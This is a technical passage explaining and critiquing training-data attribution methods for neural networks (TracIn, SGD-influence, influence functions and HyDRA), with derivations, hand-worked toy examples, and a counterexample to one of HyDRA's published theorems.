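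A positive score means that the updates from example i lowered the test loss, so positive again means helpful.

This formula still needs the parameters at every update. The version that Garima and colleagues recommend, TracInCP, uses only a few checkpoints saved during training. For every training example, it takes the dot product of the two gradients at each checkpoint and multiplies it by the learning rate. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that using only a few checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate. But TracInCP has the advantage of always giving two identical training images the same score. TracIn gives them different scores if they were in different batches, and Hammoudeh and Lowd report differences of up to several orders of magnitude.

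### What happens after the update

TracIn omits the factors of I − ηH and takes the test gradient at the time of each update rather than at the end of training. Each term is therefore the effect the update would have had on the test loss if training had stopped immediately afterwards. *Tracing Privacy Leakage of Language Models to Training Data* (2024) describes TracIn as dropping the Hessian term from the derivative through the training run.

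This can change the sign of a score. Take the one-number "network" again, with ten thousand copies each of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and a run that goes from 0 to 2, 3 and 3.5. The test example is 3, so the test gradients at the start of the three updates are −3, −1 and 0. The gradients of a single 10 are −10, −8 and −7. TracIn gives

(0.5/50,000) × (30 + 8 + 0) = 0.00038

so the 10 appears to help. SGD-influence gives −0.00007, and a run without this 10 does end with a test loss lower by 0.00007. The 10 helped at first because w started below 3 and the 10 pulled it upward. But each later update halved the effect of that pull, and would have brought w close to 3 in any case. By the end w had overshot 3, so what remained of the pull did harm.

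TracIn and SGD-influence correctly answer different questions. TracIn describes how the loss fell during training, while SGD-influence estimates what the loss would have been without a given example. Garima and colleagues argue that the effect of removal is the worse thing to measure when the data contain near copies. Deleting one copy may change nothing even if the copies together matter a great deal, whereas TracIn credits each copy. This is a fair objection to leave-one-out scores, but TracIn also credits an example for reductions in loss that training on the rest of the data would soon have produced without it.

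### Finding wrong labels with TracIn

Garima and colleagues tested TracIn mainly by looking for wrong labels. They first trained a network on correct data, then gave a tenth of the training images the wrong label that this network scored highest. Such errors are harder to spot than random ones. After training on the altered data, they ranked every training image by its TracIn score on itself, much as Koh and Liang had ranked emails.

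On CIFAR-10, the wrong labels reduced the test accuracy of ResNet-56, a 56-layer network, from 93.4% to 87.0%. Garima and colleagues computed TracInCP for the last layer only, at nine checkpoints 30 epochs apart. The first fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels. The figure was below 50% for influence functions, also limited to the last layer, and for representer points, a method that uses only the last layer of the finished network. TracIn also found more wrong labels than either method on MNIST, where the researchers could use all 240,000 parameters and every update. TracInCP was only slightly worse than the full version there.

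Different checkpoints also revealed different errors. On CIFAR-10, the 30th checkpoint revealed more mislabeled deer and frogs, and the 150th more trucks, probably because the network learned the classes at different times. By the end of training, the network fitted 99.6% of its training labels, including nearly all the wrong ones. The mislabeled examples would then have had small gradients, which may partly explain why methods that use only the final parameters did worse.

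These results show that TracIn is good at finding wrong labels, but they are weak evidence that it can explain predictions. The experiment compares each training image with itself, so each dot product is the squared length of one gradient. This shows that mislabeled images have large gradients during training, but it does not test whether TracIn can identify the training images that affected the prediction for a different image. Garima and colleagues evaluated that mostly by inspecting examples by eye, and they did not compare the scores with the results of retraining.

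They did check the approximation for single updates. On MNIST, the predicted and actual changes in the loss of 100 test images had a Pearson correlation of 0.978. This supports the formula for individual updates, but doesn't test how one update affects the next.

### Strengths, weaknesses and cost

Hammoudeh and Lowd list several advantages of TracIn. It needs no Hessian and does not assume that training has converged, so it works even on a partly trained network. Because the score is a sum over time, its terms show when in training an example mattered. It can also find examples that had a large effect early on but have almost no gradient at the end.

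Hammoudeh and Lowd consider TracIn's main theoretical weakness to be that its derivation assumes gradient descent without momentum, which few people use for large networks. As in other gradient methods, long gradients also produce large dot products whatever their direction. Training examples that the network gets wrong can therefore seem important for every prediction, while those it classifies confidently seem unimportant. Garima and colleagues encountered this problem and removed misclassified training examples from their lists to see a clearer pattern. Hammoudeh and Lowd recommend dividing each gradient by its length.

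TracIn has remained popular anyway. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning, chose it for its simplicity, efficiency and widespread use. Garima and colleagues had already applied it to ImageNet's 1.28 million training images by using three checkpoints and compressing the last layer's gradients to 1,472 numbers per image. The compression multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, which preserves dot products on average. Once the compressed gradients are stored, scoring a new test image only requires computing its own compressed gradients and their dot products with the stored ones.

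The original algorithm for SGD-influence has no such shortcut. To explain the predictions for all 10,000 MNIST test images, it would need 10,000 backward passes through the run, or 156 million Hessian-vector products. TracInCP with nine checkpoints would need 540,000 gradients, one for each training and test image at each checkpoint, followed by dot products. But even with a checkpoint for every update, TracInCP would not capture how one update affects later ones. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* later included those effects without a separate pass for each test example. As Deng and colleagues explain, it approximates each Hessian using gradients, so one backward pass produces a vector for every training example, and these vectors can be used for any test example.

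## 2021: how HyDRA computes a contribution

HyDRA, by Chen and colleagues, uses forward accumulation. As the network trains, HyDRA updates a vector for each training example that measures how sensitive the parameters are to that example, and we keep the final vectors. To explain a new prediction, we compute one test gradient and take its dot product with each vector. SGD-influence works backwards from a test loss, so every new test loss requires another pass through the recorded run.

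Exact forward accumulation would need 780 million Hessian-vector products for the small MNIST run, so HyDRA has two versions, an exact one that uses these products and a fast one that leaves them out.

### The recurrence

Write z_t for the parameter sensitivity dw_t/dε_i of training example i after update t. Chen and colleagues write ∇_{t,i} and call this vector, too, the hypergradient. If every step uses all the training data, the gradient for step t is

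g_{t−1} = Σ_k (1/N + ε_k) ∇ℓ_k(w_{t−1}) + λw_{t−1}

Changing ε_i affects this gradient in two ways. It changes the weight of ∇ℓ_i directly, and it has already shifted the parameters w_{t−1} through all the earlier updates. Differentiating gives

dg_{t−1}/dε_i = ∇ℓ_i(w_{t−1}) + H_{t−1} z_{t−1} + λz_{t−1}

From here on, H is the Hessian of the average loss on the examples alone, because the penalty for weight decay has its own term, λz. Substituting this into the update rule w_t = w_{t−1} − η_t g_{t−1} gives HyDRA's recurrence for plain gradient descent:

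z_t = (1 − η_t λ) z_{t−1} − η_t H_{t−1} z_{t−1} − η_t ∇ℓ_i(w_{t−1})

This is the forward recurrence of Franceschi and colleagues with a data weight as the hyperparameter, and it again starts from z_0 = 0.

The last term is the direct effect. Giving example i slightly more weight makes the step go slightly further in the direction that lowers the loss on that example. At the first update this is the only term that isn't zero.

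The middle term is the only one that accounts for how the shift so far changes the gradients of the other training examples. As in SGD-influence, it shrinks the shift where the loss curves upward and enlarges it where the loss curves downward.

The first term is the old shift, slightly reduced by weight decay. In the MNIST run, λ was 2 × 10⁻⁵ and the learning rate was 0.01, falling to 0.001 at epoch 5. Momentum makes the effective steps about ten times larger, but even so, from the first update to the last, weight decay removes only about 1% of a shift. Almost all the change in a shift after the example causes it therefore comes from the Hessian term.

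Hammoudeh and Lowd derive the same recurrence in an appendix and get one more term, ε_i times the Hessian of the loss on example i times z. This term is zero here because we take the derivative at ε_i = 0.

### Momentum and mini-batches

With momentum, the running total v_t also depends on the data weight, so we need a second vector, u_t = dv_t/dε_i. Differentiating the two update formulas gives

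u_t = p u_{t−1} + H_{t−1} z_{t−1} + λz_{t−1} + ∇ℓ_i(w_{t−1})

z_t = z_{t−1} − η_t u_t

Both vectors start at zero. Suppose that example i appears in only one update, and ignore H and λ. Its gradient enters u at full size and shrinks to 0.9 of its previous size at each later update, while each update subtracts η_t u_t from z. After a few dozen updates at a constant learning rate, z has moved about ten times as far as it would have without momentum. If the example appears in the last batch instead, its gradient moves z only once.

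With mini-batches, H is the Hessian of the loss on the current batch. The direct effect is (N/B) ∇ℓ_i(w_{t−1}) if example i is in the batch and zero otherwise. In the MNIST run, N/B is about 781 and each image appears in about one update in 781, so on average the direct effect is as large as with full batches.

The recurrence treats every learning rate as a fixed number. This is correct for MNIST, where Chen and colleagues set the schedule in advance. For CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (a set of small images of clothing), they lowered the learning rate whenever the sum of the training and validation losses had not fallen for two epochs. Removing an example could change when that happens, and a derivative that holds the recorded schedule fixed misses this effect.

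### Leaving out the Hessian

The fast version sets H to zero:

u_t = p u_{t−1} + λz_{t−1} + (N/B) ∇ℓ_i(w_{t−1}), without the last term if example i is not in the batch

z_t = z_{t−1} − η_t u_t

This assumes that every gradient in the run would have stayed the same if the parameters had shifted. Without momentum and weight decay, z_T/N in the fast version is the sum of the steps that example i contributed to training. To estimate the network without that example, the fast version subtracts those steps from the final parameters and leaves the other examples' steps unchanged.

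Chen and colleagues give two reasons for removing the Hessian-vector products. Each product usually takes two additional backward passes, and its result can contain truncation and discretization errors, as with finite differences. The first reason is strong, but the second is less convincing because the method they cite, from Pearlmutter's 1994 paper *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, is exact apart from rounding.

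Chen and colleagues also argue that errors in the hypergradients matter less for explaining predictions than for tuning hyperparameters. Tuning uses hypergradients to change the hyperparameters repeatedly, so errors can build up from one change to the next, whereas HyDRA uses them only to assign credit for a single run. The argument is reasonable, but errors can still build up within the run, because each sensitivity depends on the one before. Chen and colleagues prove that the total error stays bounded under certain conditions.

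Their Algorithm 1 computes the fast sensitivity of one training example alongside ordinary training:

1. Before training, set the vectors u and z to zero.
2. At each update, check whether the current batch contains the example.
3. If it does, replace u with pu + λz + (N/B) ∇ℓ_i, where the gradient comes from the parameters before the update. If it doesn't, replace u with pu + λz.
4. Replace z with z − η_t u, using the new u.
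5. After the last update, return z.

HyDRA computes the example's contribution to any test loss by taking the dot product of z with the test gradient and multiplying by −1/N.

The algorithm that Chen and colleagues published in the AAAI proceedings contains a misprint. The two cases in step 3 are swapped, so the algorithm as printed adds the example's gradient at exactly the updates that did not use the example. The preprint has them in the correct order. Both versions label the gradient with the index t, although the derivation requires the parameters from step t − 1.

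The fast version saves most of its time in step 3. In the exact version, every update requires a Hessian-vector product for every tracked example, including those outside the batch, because the batch's gradient also depends on the shifts those examples caused earlier. In the fast version, an example outside the batch needs only a little arithmetic, which is the same for every example and every parameter, so a program can postpone it and apply all the missed updates at once when the example next appears. The whole MNIST run then requires one gradient each time an image appears, or about a million single-image gradients, instead of the Hessian-vector products over whole batches. Chen and colleagues measured a nearly thousandfold speed-up on a larger network.

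### Four numbers by hand

A small example shows how much the estimates can differ. The network is again a single number w, and the training examples are 0, 0, 0 and 4. The loss on each is half its squared distance from w. Training starts at w = 0 and takes three full-batch steps with a learning rate of 0.5, without momentum or weight decay. The average gradient is w − 1, so each step halves the distance to 1, and w goes to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. The test example is 1, so the final test loss is 0.0078 and the test gradient is −0.125.

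We want the contribution of the 4. The gradient of its loss is w − 4 and the Hessian is 1, so the exact recurrence halves the old sensitivity at each step and adds half the distance from w to 4. The fast version adds the same amounts but doesn't halve anything:

| Update | w before the update | Gradient for the 4 | Exact sensitivity after the update | Fast sensitivity after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
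| 1 | 0 | −4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −3.5 | 2.75 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −3.25 | 3 | 5.375 |

The exact contribution is −(1/4) × (−0.125) × 3 = 0.094, and the fast version gives 0.168. The influence function at the final parameters gives 0.098, and TracIn, with the factor η/N, gives 0.820. All four estimates indicate that the 4 helps.

To find the true change, we set the weight of the 4 to zero and train again. The remaining examples are all 0, so w never changes and the test loss stays at 0.5. Removing the 4 therefore raises the test loss by 0.492.

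None of the estimates is close to this, but part of the reason is that we removed a quarter of the training data. We can separate that problem from the others by copying each number ten thousand times and removing a single 4. The run stays the same, and each estimate becomes ten thousand times smaller. The table divides every estimate by the true change in both cases, so 1 is a perfect estimate:

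| Method | Estimate for the 4 | Estimate divided by true change, 4 examples | Estimate divided by true change, 40,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact derivative | 0.094 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| Fast version | 0.168 | 0.34 | 1.79 |
| Influence function | 0.098 | 0.20 | 1.04 |
| TracIn | 0.820 | 1.67 | 8.75 |

The exact derivative fails with four examples only because it is a straight-line estimate of a large change. Most of the error comes from the test loss. The derivative predicts that w will fall from 0.875 to 0.125, when it actually falls to 0. This is fairly close, and putting w = 0.125 into the test loss gives a rise of 0.375. But the estimate uses the slope of the test loss at w = 0.875, where the curve is almost flat, so it predicts a rise of only 0.094. This problem can easily arise in a real network, because the test gradient is small for any test example the network already classifies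 confidently and correctly.

With 40,000 examples, this error almost disappears for a single 4, but it returns if we remove all ten thousand 4s and add up their contributions. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that a group of related examples generally has a larger effect than the sum of the separate effects, as it does here. But in the earlier example with the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the estimate was too large.

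The fast version has a different problem, which more data does not fix. Its sensitivity is 1.79 times the correct value because it leaves out how the other examples respond. The first update contributed 2 to the sensitivity, which the two later updates should have reduced to 0.5. The second update contributed 1.75, which the third should have reduced to 0.875.

Over the three updates, the 4 moved w up by 1.344 and each 0 moved it down by 0.156, for a final value of 0.875. The fast version subtracts only the 4's steps, which gives w = −0.469, below every number in the training data. Its mistake is to keep the downward steps from the three 0s, which happened only because the 4 had moved w up.

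If training continued, the exact sensitivity would settle at 3, while the fast one would keep growing by about 1.5 per update. Weight decay would eventually limit that growth, but this example doesn't use it. With four examples, the fast estimate is closer to the truth than the exact derivative, but only by luck, because two errors partly cancel. The fast version overestimates the shift in w, and the straight-line approximation underestimates that shift's effect on the test loss.

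The influence function is fairly accurate here, although it assumes that training has reached the minimum at w = 1, where the sensitivity would be exactly 3. Applying the formula at w = 0.875 gives 3.125, which is 4% too high. The history of the run hardly matters in this example because the average loss has a single minimum and the same curvature everywhere, which is not guaranteed for deep networks.

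TracIn's estimate is furthest from the effect of removal, mainly because it uses the test gradients at the start of the three updates (−1, −0.5 and −0.25), which are all larger in magnitude than the final −0.125.

The TracIn scores in this example also add up to more than the fall in test loss. The loss fell by 0.492 during training, but TracIn gives 0.820 to the 4 and −0.055 to each 0, for a total of 0.656. The steps are so large that the slope at the start of each one overstates the fall. Garima and colleagues derive TracIn for small steps, for which the total would be close to the actual fall.

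### The fast version and TracIn

The fast version and TracIn both ignore the Hessian, and their formulas turn out to be almost identical. Without momentum and weight decay, unrolling the fast recurrence gives

z_T = −Σ_t (η_t N/B) ∇ℓ_i(w_{t−1})

where the sum covers the updates whose batches contained example i. Multiplying by the test gradient and by −1/N gives the contribution to the loss on test example j:

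C(i, j) ≈ Σ_t (η_t/B) ∇ℓ_j(w_T) · ∇ℓ_i(w_{t−1})

TracIn is the same sum with ∇ℓ_j(w_{t−1}) in place of ∇ℓ_j(w_T). Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that this is the only difference, even though the two methods are meant to estimate different things. In the example with four numbers, replacing −1, −0.5 and −0.25 each with −0.125 in the TracIn sum changes the result from 0.820 to 0.168.

We also get the fast version by replacing every factor I − ηH in SGD-influence with I. Like SGD-influence, it uses the test gradient at the end of training, but like TracIn, it ignores how later updates change an earlier shift in the parameters.

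Because the final test gradient is the same in every term, we can factor it out of the sum. The training gradients then add up to one vector per training example, which doesn't depend on the test example. TracIn can't do this because it pairs each training gradient with the test gradient from the same point in training. To handle new test examples as quickly, TracInCP would need to store a gradient for each training example at each checkpoint. With nine checkpoints and no compression, that would take 111 gigabytes for the small MNIST network, compared with 12 for HyDRA's final vectors.

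Momentum and weight decay hardly change this relationship. Once H is removed, they only set each gradient's weight in the sum. Momentum multiplies most of these weights by about ten, with smaller factors for the last few updates and for those just before a cut in the learning rate. If momentum multiplied every weight by the same number, it would not change the ranking of the training examples.

The learning rate matters more. In the MNIST run it was ten times higher at the start, so about three quarters of the total weight falls on the first quarter of the run. Gradients also tend to be larger at that stage, when the network still makes many mistakes. The fast scores therefore depend heavily on early training, but they omit the Hessian term, which is needed to measure how much of those early shifts survived.

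### Time and memory

Chen and colleagues state that tracking one example takes O(T|w|) time and O(|w|) memory, where T is the number of updates and |w| is the number of parameters. These bounds hold for both versions because a Hessian-vector product also takes time proportional to |w|. The fast version is faster by a constant factor, which the notation omits.

The HyDRA paper tested how the fast version's running time grows by training three networks, with 61,706, 176,122 and 2.2 million parameters, while tracking 400, 2,000 or 10,000 examples. The time per tracked example and per parameter did not rise as the networks or the number of examples grew, so the total time grew no faster than the formula predicts.

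Memory is the bigger obstacle. For the small MNIST network, the vectors u and z each contain 61,706 four-byte numbers, so tracking one training example takes about half a megabyte, and tracking all 50,000 takes about 25 gigabytes. The network's own parameters fit in a quarter of a megabyte. After training we can discard u, which leaves 12 gigabytes.

The storage required grows with both the size of the network and the size of the dataset. For the CIFAR-10 network, with 176,122 parameters and 40,000 training images, the two vectors for all the images take 56 gigabytes. Chen and colleagues measured running times on a machine with 32 gigabytes of main memory and a one-terabyte solid-state drive. A network with a billion parameters would need 8 gigabytes for each training example, or 8 terabytes for 1,000. At that size, we could track a few suspicious examples but not a whole dataset.

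Tracking the examples in groups saves memory, but each group then needs its own pass through the same updates. This requires either repeating the training exactly or saving the parameters at every step. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe HyDRA as a calculation on saved parameters, so they count storage for the training trajectory among its requirements. Algorithm 1 runs during training and doesn't need this storage, but we have to decide before training which examples to track.

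The fast version can save much more space if we already know which predictions we want to explain. It has no Hessian to mix the parameters with one another, so the dot products of u and z with a fixed test gradient follow the same recurrence as the vectors themselves. We can train once to get the final test gradient, then repeat the run and keep only two numbers for each pair of a training example and a test example. This would reduce the 25 gigabytes to 400 kilobytes for one test loss, or to 4 gigabytes for all 10,000 MNIST test images. However, we would have to repeat the run again for each new test example, which loses HyDRA's main convenience.

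### How HyDRA compares with TracIn

Hammoudeh and Lowd find that HyDRA shares many of TracIn's strengths, including its ability to detect examples that mattered only early in training.

The HyDRA paper also describes two advantages over TracIn. The first is speed when there are many predictions to explain. The paper estimates that HyDRA could be orders of magnitude faster once the sensitivities have been computed. In the MNIST run, explaining the prediction for a new test image takes HyDRA 50,000 dot products. The full version of TracIn would need the gradient for that image at all 15,600 updates and a million dot products with training gradients.

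The second advantage is that HyDRA handles momentum with little extra work, while adding momentum to TracIn would require substantial changes and make it much less simple. This advantage is smaller for the fast version of HyDRA than for the exact one, because in the fast version momentum mostly multiplies the scores by a common factor.

As disadvantages of HyDRA, they list the Hessian-vector products in the exact version and the memory use, which grows with the number of examples times the number of parameters, while TracIn's grows only with their sum. They conclude that HyDRA's memory use may rule it out for large models. Their summary table also marks HyDRA, but not TracIn, as sensitive to hyperparameters. It is hard to see why this would apply to the fast version, which uses only the training run's own settings, whereas TracInCP also requires a choice of checkpoints.

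Hammoudeh and Lowd say the fast version gains speed but is less precise about the test example, because it uses one test gradient where TracIn uses many. That is fair if the aim is to explain how the test loss fell during training. But if we want to know what would happen without a training example, the final test gradient is the correct one, because only the finished network makes the prediction. In that case, the fast version loses precision because it leaves the Hessian out of the other factor, the sensitivity.

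## 2021: what is lost by leaving out the Hessian

The fast version of HyDRA omits the Hessian term, which describes how the other training examples' gradients change when one example shifts the parameters. In the example with four numbers, this omission made the estimated sensitivity 79% too large after three updates. Chen and colleagues argue that errors should be smaller in practice, citing theorems that bound the error and measurements on a small network. The theorems guarantee almost nothing, and one of them is false. The measurements are better evidence, but they compare the fast version only with the exact derivative, not with retraining.

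### How the error builds up

Write z_t for the exact sensitivity of the parameters to training example i, and z̃_t for the fast version's estimate. For plain gradient descent on all the training data, removing the Hessian term from the exact recurrence leaves

z̃_t = (1 − η_t λ) z̃_{t−1} − η_t ∇ℓ_i(w_{t−1})

The two recurrences use gradients from the same training run, so the last term cancels when we subtract one from the other. The error e_t = z_t − z̃_t starts at zero and follows

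e_t = (1 − η_t λ) e_{t−1} − η_t H_{t−1} z_{t−1}

Each update adds an error equal to the omitted term, and weight decay slightly shrinks the error already accumulated. The example with four numbers had no weight decay, so its errors add up in full. The second update added −0.5 × 2 = −1 and the third added −0.5 × 2.75 = −1.375. The total, −2.375, is the exact sensitivity of 3 minus the fast version's 5.375.

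The new error depends on the exact sensitivity, not the estimate, so the errors add up without magnifying one another. But only weight decay or a later error in the opposite direction can reduce an existing error.

### Theorem 1: a bound that is too large to help

For their first theorem, Chen and colleagues assume that the loss has second derivatives, that its curvature lies between −L and L in every direction, that training converges, and that the learning rate never rises. They also assume that the length of the exact sensitivity stays below some number M, because estimating a sensitivity that grows without limit would be pointless. This bound rules out runs in which negative curvature makes a small shift grow enormously.

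Under these assumptions, every new error is shorter than η_1 L M. Each later update multiplies it by at most r = 1 − η_t λ, where η_t is the latest and therefore smallest learning rate. The errors then add up to a geometric series:

‖e_t‖ < η_1 L M (1 + r + r² + …) = L M η_1 / (η_t λ)

The proof in the supplement contains a mistake in the powers of 1 − ηλ when the learning rate varies, but the bound is correct. With the weight decay of 2 × 10⁻⁵ used for MNIST and a constant learning rate, the bound is 50,000 L M. If we estimated zero for every training example, the error would be the exact sensitivity, whose norm is less than M by assumption. Theorem 1 therefore guarantees a smaller error than estimating zero only if L is below 0.00002, which would mean that the loss is almost perfectly flat.

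Lowering the learning rate even makes the bound worse. Smaller steps add smaller errors, but the bound rises to 500,000 L M after the tenfold cut in the MNIST schedule because the proof treats every error as if it had arisen at the initial learning rate. If we use the actual rate at each update and ignore weight decay, the error is at most L M times the sum of the learning rates, or about 50 L M for the MNIST schedule. This bound is much smaller, but still too loose to be useful for a trained network. With small steps, gradient descent covers about 63% of the distance to a minimum in a given direction by the time the sum of the learning rates, multiplied by the curvature, reaches 1. Once a network has got that far in its most steeply curved direction, the bound is at least M, so it guarantees no more accuracy than an estimate of zero would.

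For long runs at a constant learning rate, the bound in Theorem 1 can't be tightened without further assumptions, because the error can get as large as the bound allows. This happens, for example, when the network is a single number w, the training examples are −1 and 1, and the loss on each is half its squared distance from w. If training starts at the minimum, w = 0, with λ = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.5, then w never moves, and the gradient of the loss on the example −1 is always 1. The exact sensitivity to that example approaches −1/1.01 = −0.99, while the fast one approaches −1/0.01 = −100, so the error and the bound both approach 99.

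If training continues long enough at a constant learning rate and the parameters settle, the fast sensitivity approaches −∇ℓ_i/λ. The contribution is then a multiple of the dot product of the training and test gradients, with no correction for curvature. Koh and Liang had found this score misleading when they left the inverse Hessian out of their formula. HyDRA's experiments stop far short of this limit. At a learning rate of 0.01, the fast version would need about 3.5 million updates of plain gradient descent to get halfway there, and the MNIST run has 15,600.

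The experiments also don't meet all of the theorem's conditions. Chen and colleagues replaced the smooth units in the MNIST network with ReLUs, which output zero for a negative input and the input itself otherwise. The resulting loss has corners, where second derivatives do not exist. The theorems also cover only plain gradient descent on the full training data, but all the experiments used momentum and mini-batches. The theorems extend easily to mini-batches if L also limits the curvature of the loss on each batch. Momentum makes the effective steps about ten times larger, so the errors build up faster.

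The accuracy of formulas of this kind can depend heavily on the optimizer. Deng and colleagues trained networks with AdamW, which uses momentum and rescales the step for each parameter separately. In all their settings, a formula derived for AdamW predicted the measured effects better than one derived for plain stochastic gradient descent.

### Theorem 2: a counterexample

In their second theorem, Chen and colleagues add the condition that the learning rate decays exponentially, so that η_{t+1} = cη_t for some c between 0 and 1 − η_1 λ. They then reach the stronger conclusion that the error of the fast version goes to zero as training continues.

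This would be surprising, because weight decay is what shrinks old errors, and its effect vanishes along with the learning rate. The proof in the April 2025 version of the supplement shows that the error is at most a constant times (1 − η_t λ)^t. Its last step is the claim that this factor goes to zero. The factor actually goes to 1, because η_t = η_1 c^{t−1} shrinks much faster than t grows. It would go to zero if the learning rate were constant, as 0.995^t does.

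The proof has a gap, and a small counterexample shows that the theorem is also false. The counterexample is not from the paper and can be checked by hand. The training examples are again −1 and 1, and the loss on each is half its squared distance from w, so the average loss has curvature 1 and its minimum at 0. Training starts at w = 1 with λ = 0.01. The learning rate is 0.5 at the first update and halves at each later update, so η_1 = c = 0.5.

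We want the sensitivity to the data weight of the −1. The gradient of its loss is w + 1, which is 2 at the start, so after one update both versions give −0.5 × 2 = −1. The first update has also moved w to 1 − 0.5 × 1.01 = 0.495. At the second update, the learning rate is 0.25 and the gradient is 1.495, so

exact: −1 × (1 − 0.25 × 1.01) − 0.25 × 1.495 = −1.121

fast: −1 × (1 − 0.25 × 0.01) − 0.25 × 1.495 = −1.371

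Continuing in the same way gives:

| Update | Learning rate | w before the update | Exact sensitivity | Fast sensitivity | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.495 | −1.121 | −1.371 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.370 | −1.151 | −1.541 | 0.390 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.323 | −1.161 | −1.623 | 0.462 |
| 5 | 0.03125 | 0.303 | −1.165 | −1.663 | 0.498 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.284 | −1.169 | −1.703 | 0.534 |

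The error rises at every update and settles near 0.53, so the fast version ends up 46% too large. All the conditions of the theorem hold. The loss is smooth, L is 1, M can be 1.2, the parameter converges, and c is below 1 − η_1 λ = 0.995. The parameter converges to 0.284, short of the minimum, because the learning rates add up to only 1, but the theorem requires only convergence.

The sum of the learning rates also explains why the error can't vanish. Even over infinitely many steps, weight decay can remove at most 1% of any error (λ × 1 = 0.01), so at least 99% of each error remains. The errors in this example all have the same sign, so they don't cancel.

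With its last step corrected, the proof shows that the error stays below roughly L M η_1/(1 − c), which is again L M times the sum of the learning rates. The supplement also contains two variants of the theorems that assume that the Hessian converges instead of assuming a limit L on the curvature. One of them again concludes that the error vanishes under exponential decay. The same counterexample refutes it, because the Hessian there is always 1 and so converges.

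No correction seems to have appeared. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) do not mention one in *aaai hydra*, their public code repository, and Hammoudeh and Lowd repeat that the error is bounded "under mild assumptions" without discussing how large the bound is. The mistake doesn't affect the algorithm, which doesn't use the theorem, but it leaves experiments as the only support for dropping the Hessian.

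### The size of the error on Fashion-MNIST

Chen and colleagues measured the error on LeNet-5, the small convolutional network they also used for MNIST. They tracked 500 images from Fashion-MNIST, 1% of each class, with both the exact and the fast version. They trained for 200 epochs, instead of their standard 20 for this dataset, and recorded the average length of the error vector every four epochs. The average length levelled off at 0.74 after about 70 epochs, which they took as agreement with the theory.

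The levelling off is weak evidence for the theorems, since the learning-rate schedule would produce it anyway. In this run, the learning rate halved whenever the loss stopped improving for two epochs, so it was probably very small by epoch 70. At such a small learning rate, both sensitivities almost stop changing, and so does the difference between them, however large it is. The error in the counterexample levels off for the same reason. If anything, the result counts against Theorem 2, because repeated halving is close to exponential decay and the error showed no sign of going to zero in the remaining 130 epochs.

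It is also hard to tell whether 0.74 is large, because the paper doesn't give the length of the sensitivities. We can roughly estimate it from the recurrence. At the initial learning rate of 0.01, with momentum and 50,000 training images, one appearance of an image moves its sensitivity by about 0.01 × 10 × 781 = 78 times the length of that image's gradient. If those gradients had lengths near 1 early in training, an error of 0.74 would be small, but the paper doesn't report their lengths, so this is only a guess.

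A contribution uses only the part of the sensitivity that lies along the test gradient, so the direction of the error vector matters more than its length. Suppose a network has two parameters, and the loss curves steeply in the first and is nearly flat in the second. The exact sensitivity is (1, 30), but the fast version gives (50, 30) because it ignores the curvature that should have shrunk the first entry. The error has length 49, more than the exact sensitivity itself. With a test gradient of (0.01, 1), the dot products are 30.01 and 30.5, so the contributions differ by less than 2%. With a test gradient of (1, 0.01), they are 1.3 and 50.3, so the fast score is about 39 times the exact one.

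Something like the first case may be common when the test loss is an average over many examples. Training makes the fastest progress in steeply curved directions, so by the end the remaining gradient usually lies mostly in flat ones. A single misclassified image can easily have a large gradient in a steeply curved direction, and the fast version could then do much worse.

### Signs and ranks

Chen and colleagues also compared the contributions directly. They used the exact version as the standard and measured how far the fast version and influence functions departed from it. For the influence functions they used Koh and Liang's sampling method, starting at epoch 100, when training was close to convergence. The averages from then on, with standard deviations in brackets, were:

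| | Fast version of HyDRA | Influence functions |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions with the wrong sign | 1.4% (0.2) | 13.0% (1.3) |
| Spearman correlation with the exact version | 0.986 (0.002) | 0.820 (0.024) |

For 500 images, these percentages correspond to about 7 wrong signs for the fast version and 65 for influence functions. Signs matter when we want to delete harmful examples, but a wrong sign does little damage if the contribution is close to zero. The paper doesn't report how large the contributions with wrong signs were.

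On this network, leaving out the Hessian, as the fast version does, hardly changed which images ranked as helpful and which as harmful. But a rank correlation can be high even when the scale is badly wrong. If the fast version made every contribution ten times too large, the correlation would be 1 and no sign would change. So the experiment supports using the fast scores to rank training examples, but not to predict how much the test loss would change without one of them. The same limit applies to the −0.31 for the ambiguous 5 and the misclassified 6, if it came from the fast version.

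The comparison with influence functions is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues conclude that accounting for the whole training trajectory is important, and that ignoring it increases the error by 11.6% to 16.6%. Both figures are differences between columns of the table. The first is a difference in percentage points of wrong signs (0.130 − 0.014), and the second is a difference in correlation (0.986 − 0.820).

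*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) describes differentiation through the training run as a response to the limitations of influence functions, but the two don't always disagree. Suppose training settles at a minimum where the loss curves upward in every direction, and the learning rate does not fall too quickly. The exact sensitivity then stops changing only when

(H + λI) z = −∇ℓ_i

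and solving this for z gives the influence function, with weight decay counted as part of the curvature. The early history of the run no longer matters. The gap between influence functions and the exact version therefore shows that something in this experiment departed from these conditions, but it could have been several things. The network may have stopped short of a minimum because the learning rate fell so far. There may have been directions with almost no curvature, in which a shift takes far longer than 200 epochs to settle.

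Some of the gap may also come from how the influence functions were computed, since the random sampling, scaling and damping in Koh and Liang's method can all affect the result. Sampling noise would explain why the scores for influence functions fluctuated so much after epoch 100, when a small learning rate would have kept the network almost unchanged. Measuring how much the trajectory matters would require comparing the exact version with influence functions computed from an accurate inverse Hessian.

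### The missing comparison with retraining

Using the exact version as the standard also favoured HyDRA. The fast and exact versions add up the same training gradients from the same run and differ only in the Hessian term, so they should resemble each other. Chen and colleagues explain that the true contribution of an example is difficult to establish, and that both the fast version and influence functions can be seen as approximating the exact one. But the exact version itself only approximates the effect of removing an example, and they never retrained the network with any of the 500 images removed.

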